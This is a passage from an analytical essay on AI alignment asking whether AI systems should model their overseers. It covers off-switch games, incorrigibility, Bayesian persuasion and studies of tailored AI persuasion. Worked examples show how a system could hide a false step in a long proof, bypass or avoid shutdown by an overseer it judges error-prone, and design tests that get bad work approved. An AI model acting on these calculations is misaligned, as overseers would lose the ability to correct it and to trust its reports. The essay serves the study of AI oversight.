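In his sceptical reply on the Arbital page, Christiano said it would be "shocking" if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness. He thought they would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed, and only in a very well-coordinated world or one taken over by a very well-coordinated group. He was commenting on the behaviorist genie, but the objection applies at least as well to STEM AI. The best-known AI products are assistants that talk to people all day, which supports his view. Shah favoured a much less demanding policy, in which developers push AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

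### Agents in general

A system could also threaten its overseers without knowing that they are human. Another member of the audience in 2021 asked whether decision theory should be excluded. Decision theory studies how agents, meaning anything that chooses actions to reach goals, should choose. It does not seem to count as a model of humans, but a system that understood agents might attack any agent that was running it, human or not.

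Such a system could probably learn a good deal about its overseer. Somebody sends it problems and accepts or rejects its answers, so it can infer that it has an overseer with goals. *Thoughts on Human Models* notes that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them. Long proofs are also harder to check than short ones for any overseer with limited time, so the system could hide a false step late in a long proof without knowing whether its reader was a person or another program.

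Garrabrant found a system that thinks about agents in general "already scary, but not as scary" as one that thinks about humans. He was more troubled by the possibility that a system can't do anything very powerful without thinking about agents. A system that decides how to divide its effort between problems is itself a bit like an agent. He didn't know which parts of agency are unavoidable, and called this a big gap in his understanding. If some of the dangerous parts are unavoidable, many plans fail, including the plan to exclude models of humans. Shah thought that anyone who follows this plan should probably exclude reasoning about agents too.

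Excluding every model of humans would limit an AI system's usefulness much more than excluding only a model of its overseers. Game theory, AI safety, much of economics and most of computer security are about agents. Transport planning would also suffer, because planners often predict congestion by assuming that each driver takes the quickest route, given the routes other drivers take.

Developers could try to remove the system's own agency and leave its knowledge alone. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a design of this sort, which has no ambitions of its own but keeps a careful record of who said what. The design therefore doesn't exclude models of humans, even though the paper quotes a commandment from the novel *Dune*, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind". Readers who thought the police department's formula was harmless because it had no goals will find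 this design attractive. But inspectors would have to confirm that the system has no goals, and Garrabrant's doubts about reading a system's purposes from its internals apply to that too.

### The transport designer

The transit task is hard even to specify without modelling riders, so Kumar and Garrabrant's position requires a human or another system without human models to turn it into a well-specified problem that is independent of people. City planners could supply a table of flows between numbered points, a loading time for each vehicle and a penalty for each minute of delay. The system would then move units through a network without needing to know that the units were passengers. The bus program of Poudel and colleagues already works almost this way.

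A table of trips is still a human model in the broad sense, so a strict ban would forbid it. Defenders of the ban have to leave the network to human designers or permit a few crude models, as the behaviorist genie does. Permitting crude models fits awkwardly with *Thoughts on Human Models*, which advises doing human modelling either very well or not at all, but it is defensible because crude models are easier to inspect. If the system represents each passenger with three numbers, an inspector only has to check that it hasn't added a fourth, which is much easier than working out what a rich model of people is for. But defenders would then be allowing some knowledge of people and excluding the rest, based on how detailed the models are instead of whom they describe.

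The narrow proposal lets the designer know that people cling to the first cost figure they see, while a list of crude models leaves this out. The omission does not make the network worse, and it protects every reviewer, including those who join the panel later. The list can still represent passengers' dislike of packed vehicles as the share of people who will wait for the next one. But the designer may miss whatever the planners forget to list. If nobody enters the nurses who finish their shift at midnight, a designer with ordinary knowledge of people might notice the hospital on the map and ask about them. A designer that knows only flows between numbered points would see no demand there and could well cut the last bus.

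## The case that overseers should be modelled well

On the third view, the overseers are the people a system most needs to understand, because it has to learn from them what to do and when to stop. A system designing a transport network could keep the nurses' last bus if it knew what its officials cared about, even if nobody had mentioned the nurses. Supporters can accept that a good model of the overseers would also help a system deceive them, but they think a system ignorant of its overseers is useless or dangerous in other ways.

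### Information about what people want

In 2019, Shah replied to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay with an argument about information. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want very few of them. Each bit of information about the wanted behaviour halves the remaining possibilities. The most useful systems will get the most bits, interpret them correctly and act sensibly about whatever they still don't know. But a system that can do this understands people very well, so it can model them whether or not anyone intended that. Developers who want to avoid human models therefore have to settle for fewer bits and a less useful system. Shah illustrated the difference in usefulness by comparing Siri, the phone assistant, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

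Suppose the transport designer has narrowed its options to 1,024 networks, all punctual and within budget. The officials' answers to ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the network they want. If the system never learns three of those answers, eight networks remain, and seven of them suit a city with other priorities.

The system also has to know how much of its behaviour a piece of information determines. "Prefer plans with few side effects" rules out only some behaviours. Shah worried that a side-effect penalty strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would in practice stop the system from ever doing anything.

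One reply to Shah was that these bits are easy to find, because pointing a camera at almost anything in the modern world yields some information about what people value. The hard part is using that information to select a system's behaviour, which nobody knew how to do reliably. This is a fair objection to collecting information for its own sake, but it doesn't support withholding it, because a developer who found a reliable method would still need the information.

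Shah's argument concerns human models in general and is weaker against the narrow proposal. Most of what makes a transport network good holds for riders everywhere. The officials' own preferences, such as whether they would trade speed for coverage, add only a little information, and they can write some of it down. But that information decides cases like the nurses' bus. In the conversation that Bensinger edited, Shah added that there will always be some incentive to model people, since a system needs some information about their preferences to do anything they like. Overseers who give process-level feedback will supply more of that information, whether or not they mean to.

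### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI system both pursue the person's goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed the idea with colleagues at Berkeley, told Filan in 2021 that the two players differ mainly in what they know. The person knows the goal, and the system has to learn it by interacting with the person.

The simplest version of the case comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour, assuming they don't know they are being watched. A robot that studied someone's mornings this way and adopted the goals it found would want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot makes coffee for the person, who can also deliberately teach it.

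One of the paper's examples shows why a person might choose differently when a robot is learning from her. She makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If only her own two items mattered, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that took her choice at face value would conclude that she values the two exactly equally, but one that recognises she is teaching it would conclude only that she values them about equally.

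The system also needs some idea of how reliable the person is. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person teaching a robot to navigate, the robot did best when it expected her to be somewhat erratic. A robot learns nothing from her if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfection, it can't distinguish between the many goals that would lead a perfect person along the same path.

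Until recently, assistance games could be solved only in tiny cases. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first approach that scales, and reports that it gave effective help in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. In Shah's terms, picking out one of 10^400 equally likely goals takes about 1,330 bits. Minecraft is much simpler than running a city, though. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are above all a tool for analysis, and that building them into the systems of 2021 would not meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. He thought the methods of the time couldn't track uncertainty well enough for a system powerful enough to pose such a threat.

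### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a version of the best-known assistance game, which is about when a system would let someone switch it off. The system's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

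Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system running a city's buses is considering a new night timetable. It thinks the timetable is worth +10 to its overseer with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A faultless overseer would allow the timetable if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

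Now suppose the overseer errs with probability *e*, so that she allows a good timetable with probability 1 - *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 6(1 - *e*) - 4*e*, or 6 - 10*e*. This is 5 if she errs 10% of the time and 3 if she errs 30% of the time. At 40%, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting, and above that the system does better by its own estimate if it bypasses her.

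The 40% is also the system's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a system that leans towards acting will defer only to an overseer who errs less often than it expects to itself. A system that is 95% sure of the timetable will therefore bypass anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. It defers more readily when the possible loss is larger. If the loss from a bad timetable were 100 instead of 10, a system with the same 95% confidence would defer to an overseer who errs less than about 34% of the time.

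In this game, the system has a reason to defer only if it models the overseer's decision as evidence about whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the system treats the off switch as a random event, waiting is never better than choosing for itself. If the overseer decides by tossing a coin, for example, deferring is worth 1 and acting is worth 2. Developers who kept a system from learning that its overseers' decisions reflect what is good for the overseers would therefore remove its reason to defer.

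But the same model can remove the system's reason to defer if it gives the system a low opinion of the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. A responsible designer wouldn't give the child a way to shut the car down. A very capable system might come to see its adult overseers much as the designer sees the toddler.

Developers could try to protect deference by making the system very unsure of what people want. This works up to a point, but it makes the system less useful, especially when the system has more actions to choose from. Giving it a richer model of people's values may work better. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot whose model left out some of what its owner cared about was less obedient than it should have been. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient, and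 it still achieved more for its owner than a blindly obedient robot would.

### How much the system needs to know to defer

The worked example uses very little information about the overseer. The system needs an estimate of *e*, which could come from general knowledge, such as how often experienced transport officials are right. A model of the particular overseer would replace that average with an estimate for each kind of decision, which could make the system less deferential.

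Suppose the overseer errs 20% of the time overall. A system that knows only this defers to her on everything, which is worth 4 per decision. Now suppose it learns that she is wrong half the time about night routes, which make up a third of the decisions, and only 5% of the time about the rest. On night routes, deferring is worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so the system stops asking her about them. By its own estimate, this raises its average to about 4.3 per decision. But a third of its decisions no longer have an overseer, so nobody will correct them if it has misjudged her.

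The off-switch game therefore supports the third view less than it first appears to. It gives a good reason to teach a system that its overseers usually know what they want, but no clear reason to teach it each overseer's weak spots. A model of a particular overseer could also make the system more willing to defer, by showing that an unimpressive official is excellent on hospital routes. But developers who mainly want a system to stop when told would probably prefer to teach it how reliable overseers are on average.

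An AI system may not defer to its overseer even if the overseer is perfectly rational. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the person knows which version the computer runs. The paper shows that both can do best if the assistant sometimes acts without asking. For instance, if it asks only about code for the newer version, the person can infer from the question which version the code is for. Better communication would solve the problem here, but an overseer can't always absorb everything a very capable system knows.

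### When the model of the person is wrong

The system in the off-switch game may be unsure of what the person wants, but its uncertainty is of the right kind. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, drops this assumption. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and *corrigibility* is, roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.)

In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50, depending on what the person values. There is also a one in ten chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which makes the system assign the risky option a value of 2 or 54. Both values are higher than those of the safe option and shutting down, so nothing the person says can give the system a reason to stop. The disaster happens 5% of the time, for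 an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the game's highest possible gain of 2. Carey notes that wrong starting beliefs about what people value could do the same damage as the sign error.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* proposed a safeguard in which the system obeys at first, checks whether its model predicts the person's orders, and keeps obeying if the model does badly. Carey replied that a system with a faulty picture of the world could pass this check. For example, if it records "stop the bus" and "slow the bus" as the same action, its predictions of its overseer's orders will look perfect, and it will then go on slowing buses that she wants stopped.

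Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for developers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. In the example, a system with a hard-coded response to the shutdown order averages 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid the situations in which the order works, it will. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't solve this. A large reward makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong, and if the reward exactly offsets what it loses by shutting down, a trivial benefit can be enough to make it avoid shutdown. So the module also needs the rest of the system to have no incentive to bypass it. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not provide one.

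*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* weakens other assumptions. Suppose the game has 100 rounds, and the person tells the system to shut down after it proposes a bad action in the first. The system learns that the action was bad but stays on because it could still do some good in the other 99. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this case. Longer plans cause more trouble because people judge them less reliably, and a system that knows this will defer less. It could instead ask permission for every small step, such as picking up a mug, but few people want a household robot that does this.

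A researcher who had advised on that work partly defended it against Carey in the comments. The adviser argued that any method can fail if developers implement it wrongly, and that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, as far as the adviser knew, never believed their result would hold under Carey's assumptions. But the adviser accepted that mistaken certainty is a problem. If an AI is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, asking for chocolate won't help, since it may decide that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes. Another commenter wanted systems to consider several possible models of the person, because nobody can make a single model free of error.

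The vanilla case should worry supporters of the third view. A crude system asked for chocolate brings chocolate, because explaining away what someone says takes a fairly sophisticated model of them. This is a reason to keep the instruction to stop separate from the system's theories about the person giving it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design of this kind, in which deferring to people and preserving their access to the off switch are scored separately from the task and always take priority over it. If such designs work, a system needs to understand its overseers to learn what to do, but it needs much less understanding of them to know when to stop.

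### An exception for intentions

Arbital's suggested exception for the behaviorist genie allows for this difference. The genie could model some of its programmers' intentions closely, but not well enough to manipulate them. This nearly reverses the narrow proposal, because the genie would model its programmers' aims better than anyone else's. The reason for the exception is fairly clear, since Arbital concedes that limiting what an AI understands about its programmers blocks many obvious ways of teaching it what they want, even for a single command.

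The exception requires developers to separate what the overseers intend from how they judge. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* explains why they can't do this from behaviour alone. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. In one combination, people are perfectly rational and always do what they want. This explains everything people do and is simpler than any explanation that includes mistakes.

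*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes a person bidding for chocolate. The bid may depend on a number the person happened to hear first, and on how the seller describes the chocolate. These effects may be biases, or the person may really enjoy chocolate more when it has an elegant description. Six combinations of preference and bias produce identical bids, and finding the true one takes about 2.5 more bits of information. Shah ran into the same problem in experiments he described to Filan. When a program learned people's goals and biases together without extra information, the goals it learned were essentially arbitrary, and pursuing them earned about zero reward on average.

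The extra information the AI needs does not have to be about the overseer. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI that understood human concepts might need only a collection of psychology research and an instruction to treat it as roughly true. If this works, it helps the narrow proposal a good deal, because general knowledge of how people err would let the system interpret an official's choices without a file on that official's habits.

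Even with this separation, the system would still learn about the official's mistakes. Suppose she approves a route that misses the hospital. The system knows that people skim long tables, so it concludes that she wanted the hospital served and overlooked the gap. It has now learned something about both her intentions and her mistakes. After a hundred such inferences, it has a list of her mistakes, which is most of what it would need to predict the next one. Developers could discard the list and keep only the conclusions about what she wants. Or they could ask her directly, with short questions about hypothetical networks, before she has any designs to review. Her answers would contain fewer slips for the system to learn from, though they would still reveal some of her habits.

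Facts that only give a system leverage over its overseers, such as their gambling debts, are easier to leave out than facts that reveal both intentions and weaknesses. For example, an official who fears bad press may sincerely want a network that avoids controversy. A system could use information about that fear to work out what she wants and how to frighten her.

### Whether avoiding manipulation takes knowledge of the person

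A friend who knows you well can avoid pressing on your sore points, so perhaps a system needs a good model of its overseers to avoid manipulating them. *Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001* (Byrnes, 2021) describes three motives that could keep an AI from manipulating people. The AI might dislike getting caught, but then it will manipulate them once it finds a plan nobody would detect. It might want the person to be happy, but deception sometimes makes people happier. Or it might object to manipulation as such, much as some people don't like to think of themselves as manipulative.

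The first two motives depend on predicting how a particular person will react, and they fail when the prediction is good enough. Byrnes finds the third more promising. It needs only a general concept, which a system could learn from labelled examples of people treating each other well or badly, but Byrnes did not know how to make this work reliably. The concept will probably fail in unusual cases, and an AI that learns to dislike videos of Alice manipulating Bob may not object to doing the same itself.

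A system with the right motive can still mislead someone it doesn't know. Suppose the transport designer puts an honest warning about a weak bridge in the appendix on transfers, which one official never reads. The designer wasn't exploiting his habit, so it hasn't manipulated him, but he approves the bridge without knowing about the fault. A model of that official would prevent this. So would a rule that serious warnings always go on the first page, together with a question at the end asking him to confirm that he accepts the risk.

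General knowledge of people may be enough for some precautions. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a robot that takes human mistakes into account has reason to ask for confirmation, and one that takes people's beliefs into account has reason to make binding commitments, so that people can plan around what it will do. The robot's model of a person in these examples is very simple. It assumes either that people choose better options more often than worse ones, or that they choose at random some fixed fraction of the time.

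## What a model of one person adds to predicting and persuading them

Denying a system a model of its overseers protects them only if the model would give it useful information that general knowledge doesn't. Suppose a system can get a bad transport network past any official by putting a low cost figure first. Withholding information about the three officials on the panel would then do little to protect them. It would help a lot if the system could succeed only by knowing that one of them skips the appendix on transfers. So the value of modeling particular officials depends on how much they differ from one another, and standard economic theory shows how.

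### When reviewers differ

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict only the guilty, and initially thinks there is a 30% chance that this defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can't lie, but can choose what kind of investigation to run. The judge knows how the investigation works and sees whatever it finds.

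A design review can work the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of a system's 100 designs are good, the system wants all 100 approved, and the reviewer approves any design she considers at least 50% likely to be good. If the system discloses nothing, she rejects every design, because each is only 30% likely to be good. If it discloses everything, she approves only the 30 good ones. The system does best by committing to a test that passes all 30 good designs and 30 of the 70 bad ones. The reviewer knows how the test works, so she considers each passing design 50% likely to be good and approves all 60. No test can get more designs approved, because at least half of those she approves must be good and only 30 good designs exist.

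If every reviewer requires 50% confidence, the system can do all this without knowing anything about any one of them, so a model of one reviewer would add nothing.

Now suppose that the reviewers' thresholds run evenly from 0 to 1, so that some approve almost anything and others want near certainty. A system that knows only this can't get more than 30% approval, whatever it discloses or hides. When the evidence makes a design look 60% likely to be good, 60% of reviewers will approve it, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. The approval rate therefore equals the reviewers' average confidence. Since they understand the test, their average confidence across all designs has to match the share that are good, which is 30%.

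If the system knows each reviewer's threshold, it can use a different test for each. It discloses nothing to the 30% of reviewers whose thresholds are 0.3 or lower, and they approve everything. For a reviewer with a higher threshold *t*, it lets through just enough bad designs that a fraction *t* of the passing designs are good. She then approves 0.3/*t* of all designs, which is 60% at a threshold of 0.5 and 40% at 0.75. The average over all reviewers is 0.3 plus the integral of 0.3/*t* from *t* = 0.3 to *t* = 1:

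0.3 + 0.3 ln(1/0.3) ≈ 0.66

Approval rises from 30% to about 66%. Every good design passes, and so do just over half of the bad ones.

The table adds a case in between, where thresholds run evenly from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Confidence that reviewers require | Approval if the system knows only the range | Approval if it knows each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 60% | 60% |
| Evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% | 61% |
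| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 30% | 66% |

In the middle row, a system that knows only the range does best by satisfying the strictest reviewers, at 0.6, which gives it an approval rate of 0.3/0.6, or 50%. Knowing each reviewer adds nothing to the approval rate when they are identical, 11 percentage points when they differ a little and 36 when they differ a lot. Variety protects reviewers whom the system doesn't know, halving the approval rate from 60% to 30%, but it doesn't protect reviewers whom the system knows.

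The system can't get this advantage just by asking. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, study a sender who doesn't know the receiver's type, such as how strict a reviewer is. They prove that, in their class of models, a sender who asks for the type and tailors the evidence to the answer does no better than one who uses a single policy for everyone. For example, if reviewers who claim to need certainty get full disclosure, every reviewer has a reason to claim it. The system has to learn how strict a reviewer is in some other way, perhaps from past verdicts. The best single policy requires only general knowledge of people. When types cluster around one peak, roughly speaking, Kolotilin and colleagues find that the sender should reveal exactly how bad a case is if it falls below some cutoff, and reveal only that it is above the cutoff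 otherwise.

A model of one person also has to be accurate. If the system thinks a reviewer requires 50% confidence and she requires 51%, its test leaves her just short of 51% and she approves nothing. Robertson finds a similar result for a judge who minds losses more than equal gains. A prosecutor who underestimates this aversion can't persuade the judge at all. A system with only a rough idea of one reviewer might therefore do better with a cautious policy that suits most reviewers.

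Reviewers in these models are perfectly rational and differ only in their strictness or tastes. Real officials also have blind spots, and we can't work out from theory how much those vary between officials. Studies of how well models predict individuals give some idea.

### Predicting one person's choices

Chess allows an unusually clean comparison because players leave long records and a predicted move is either right or wrong. Maia, a chess program that learns from human games, is designed to predict the move a person will play rather than to find the best one. It comes in versions for different skill levels, so it has general knowledge of types of players. *Amadeus* (2026) reports that the latest version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of moves correctly.

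Researchers can train such a program further on one player's games. At first this took a lot of data. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) found that individual models were clearly better than ordinary Maia for players with at least 5,000 games. For players with only 1,000 games, the individual models didn't work, and ordinary Maia predicted many of these players better. The researchers suspected that the models had learned chance patterns in the small samples. This is another case of an inaccurate model of a particular person predicting worse than a general model.

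Newer methods need far fewer games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents Maia4All, which learns from players with thousands of recorded games and uses that as a starting point for modeling a new player. With 20 games, or about 800 positions, it gained just over 1.9 percentage points in accuracy on players it had not seen. A player's skill level seems to account for most of what is predictable, and knowing the individual lets a program predict perhaps two more moves in a hundred. This comparison is rough because the figures for Maia-3 and Maia4All come from different programs.

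There are two reasons not to dismiss those two moves. First, *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that move accuracy ignores the natural variability of human decisions. If the same player may choose different moves in the same position, no model can reach 100%, so two percentage points are a larger share of the improvement still possible. Second, average accuracy matters less to an opponent who can choose the position. If a player is unusual only in one kind of endgame, a model that captures this weakness will hardly predict better on average, but an opponent who knows about it can steer every game there. A system that wants to hide a flaw is like that opponent, because it chooses where to put the flaw.

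A lack of data may be the bigger obstacle with human overseers. An official who reviews one design a week would take about 15 years to give 800 verdicts. Someone who rates a chat assistant's answers all day could give that many in a week or two, and an AI grader could give them in minutes.

### Copies of survey respondents

Survey researchers have tried to predict individuals' responses to a much wider range of questions. In 2024, Park and colleagues used interviews and surveys to build AI agents that represented 1,052 real people. *Amadeus* describes how they tested the agents on attitudes, personality measures, economic games and experiments that the agents had not seen.

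The more recent *Twin-2K-500* (2025) draws on more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions. Its best digital twins correctly predicted 71.72% of withheld answers on average. They were 87.67% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers when researchers asked again. The study compared the twins with random guessing. A model that knew only a respondent's age, sex and education would also beat random guessing, so the result doesn't show how much the personal detail contributed.

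*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, which found little gain from rich personal data over demographics, also found that twins with full personal data were about twice as close to a demographic stereotype as to the person they were meant to copy. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed on average by 0.132 from those of twins with demographics alone and by 0.252 from those of the real people.

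Part of the problem may be how researchers supply the personal data. In *Twin-2K-500*, twins given a person's full answers as text scored 71.72%, while twins given a summary scored 68.02% with the same language model. *Synthetic Personalities* reports the same pattern in German panel data, with 500 people and 183 withheld questions. When the twins had all the available information about someone, a raw record of past answers worked better than a narrative summary for every model tested. A summary probably makes people sound more typical than they are and omits the oddities that a model of one person needs.

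More personal data can also improve general knowledge of people without producing a good model of any one person. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from the survey histories of people in a Dutch panel. The histories helped the personas match the overall spread of answers, especially on subjects tied to stable attributes and values, but the personas remained limited at predicting individuals. Such personas could help a transport planner estimate how many riders would accept a transfer, but they would be much less useful to a system trying to predict one official's vote.

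A twin may also be accurate on only one kind of question. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a program that learns which of a person's survey answers matter for a given prediction, and in which direction. Its rules worked for new people and new products in a pricing task, but the study offers no evidence that they carry over to other topics. If this is typical, an official's shopping history would help little in predicting how they judge a bus network.

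*Beyond Demographics* (2025) is the study most relevant to overseers, because it concerns people who rate texts, and human raters help decide which answers a language model learns to give. Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict how particular people would rate texts on subjective qualities. Adding each rater's gender, age, race and education did not significantly help, but training on the rater's own earlier ratings helped "by a relatively large margin". Earlier ratings also helped the digital twins in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness*.

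So an overseer's past judgments of similar things seem to be the best guide to their future ones. Ages, job titles and biographies are much less useful. If developers removed the transport panel's personnel files from a system's data but left in the panel's old verdicts, the system would still have the more useful information for predicting the panel's decisions.

### Trials of tailored persuasion

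A model of one person could make an AI system slightly better at predicting that person but no better at changing their mind. Testing this requires trials in which an AI argues for the same position with and without knowledge of the person.

The best-known trial is reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In it, 900 people debated social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either a human or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. Part of this difference may come from GPT-4 being good at debating, so the figure shouldn't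 be read as the effect of the personal information alone.

The paper originally stated that tailored GPT-4 also did significantly better than untailored GPT-4. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew that statement because of a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with tailoring, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the trial is compatible with both no benefit and a very large one. Human opponents with the same information did no better than those without it.

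A much larger project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), could detect small effects. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Without tailoring, a conversation moved people's opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Some models received the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, while others had further training on personal data or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. None of these methods added more than one point in any study. By contrast, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.34 points to 10.60.

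Hackenburg and colleagues conclude, in line with the economic theory, that tailoring can work only if people respond differently to the same message. Their results suggest that these differences are small. On political questions, people seem to be more like the reviewers who all require about 50% confidence than the ones whose thresholds range from 0% to 100%.

Smaller studies of political messages had already suggested this. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's attributes were no more persuasive than its generic ones, however many attributes it used. One explanation is that the best argument for a policy is the same for most people. Another is that GPT-4 was inaccurate about what different groups believe. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, stress that they tested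 only one model with one prompting method, and that they expect others to find advantages to tailoring. Argyle et al. (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), participants' views moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

### Why the newest trials disagree

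The largest effect of tailoring on a decision comes from *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), in which 240 American investors ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. The investors then discussed their ranking with an AI, which argued for a ranking assigned to it in advance, and ranked the companies again. For half of them, the AI tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their income, age, household and wish for security. Of the investors who received tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Tailoring roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's conversational style to the investor's personality had no reliable effect.

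*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found almost the opposite. In the study, 407 British people judged a budget for a fictional flood barrier. An expert panel recommended the budget, and an AI then argued against the experts. For some participants, the AI explained its points with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. These analogies alone made the AI less persuasive, and people's confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less than it did after talking to a neutral assistant. A warm tone alone also made the AI less persuasive, but an AI that used both was about as persuasive as the neutral one.

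Both trials used GPT-5.4 and kept the underlying arguments constant. The most likely reason for the difference is that the investors' details mattered to the decision. Someone close to retirement has good reason to weigh risk differently, so relating a company's prospects to their age can strengthen an argument. A love of gardening, however, is irrelevant to whether a flood barrier costs too much. This explanation fits an earlier argument by Teeny and Matz, cited by Yazan and colleagues, that tailoring to a trait shouldn't help if the recipient doesn't care about that trait. The analogies also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding any reasons, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding may have diluted the arguments. When they adjusted for length and readability, the effects of tailoring alone and warmth alone were no longer significant.

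This also makes the investment result less alarming. If tailored advice persuades people because it addresses their actual circumstances, some of its effect is legitimate. In this trial, though, the AI was assigned an arbitrary ranking to argue for, and it could make any of six rankings look right for someone of the investor's age and income. The result also depends on the measure, since tailoring changed how people ranked the companies but made no detectable difference to how likely they said they were to invest in the AI's top-ranked company.

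Persuaders can harm their cause by tailoring a message to the wrong sort of person. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two experiments. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one experiment, where the human writers were addressing their own demographic group. Mistargeted appeals did consistently worse than generic ones. A transport system with a mistaken model of an official could fail in the same way, by addressing worries the official doesn't have.

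Some researchers have credited tailoring with effects it may not have caused. Yazan and colleagues point out that Costello and colleagues personalised every conversation in their experiment, so it couldn't show how persuasive the same AI would have been without personal information. Lin and colleagues at first identified personalisation as the most effective strategy in three political experiments. In a fourth, they added a group without personalisation and found no significant difference between the two conditions.

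The results also depend on what researchers measure. In the flood-barrier trial, tailoring changed people's confidence but not their decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested personalised advertisements on a real platform and found that people's ratings of an advertisement's appeal could differ from what they then did. Ratings may also fail to reveal influence on a reviewer. In the investment trial, tailoring changed rankings but had no detectable effect on how correct, trustworthy or intelligent people thought the AI was, although they noticed the tailoring and said it had influenced them more.

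### Knowledge of the moment, and longer contact

Most of these trials gave the AI a fixed profile, but a system might learn more from watching how someone reacts. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot secretly or openly received the person's heart rate and pupil size after each reply. Opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and in 12 of 46 without them (26%). Although the signals are physiological, they count as especially intimate knowledge of a particular person because they described one person at one moment.

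The result is striking, but the evidence is weak. The sample was very small, and the chatbot that received the signals was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The other version had neither the signals nor these instructions, so the trial can't show which made the difference. The version with the signals used a question mark in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% for the other version. It may have persuaded people partly by asking less and asserting more, which it could have done without heart rate data.

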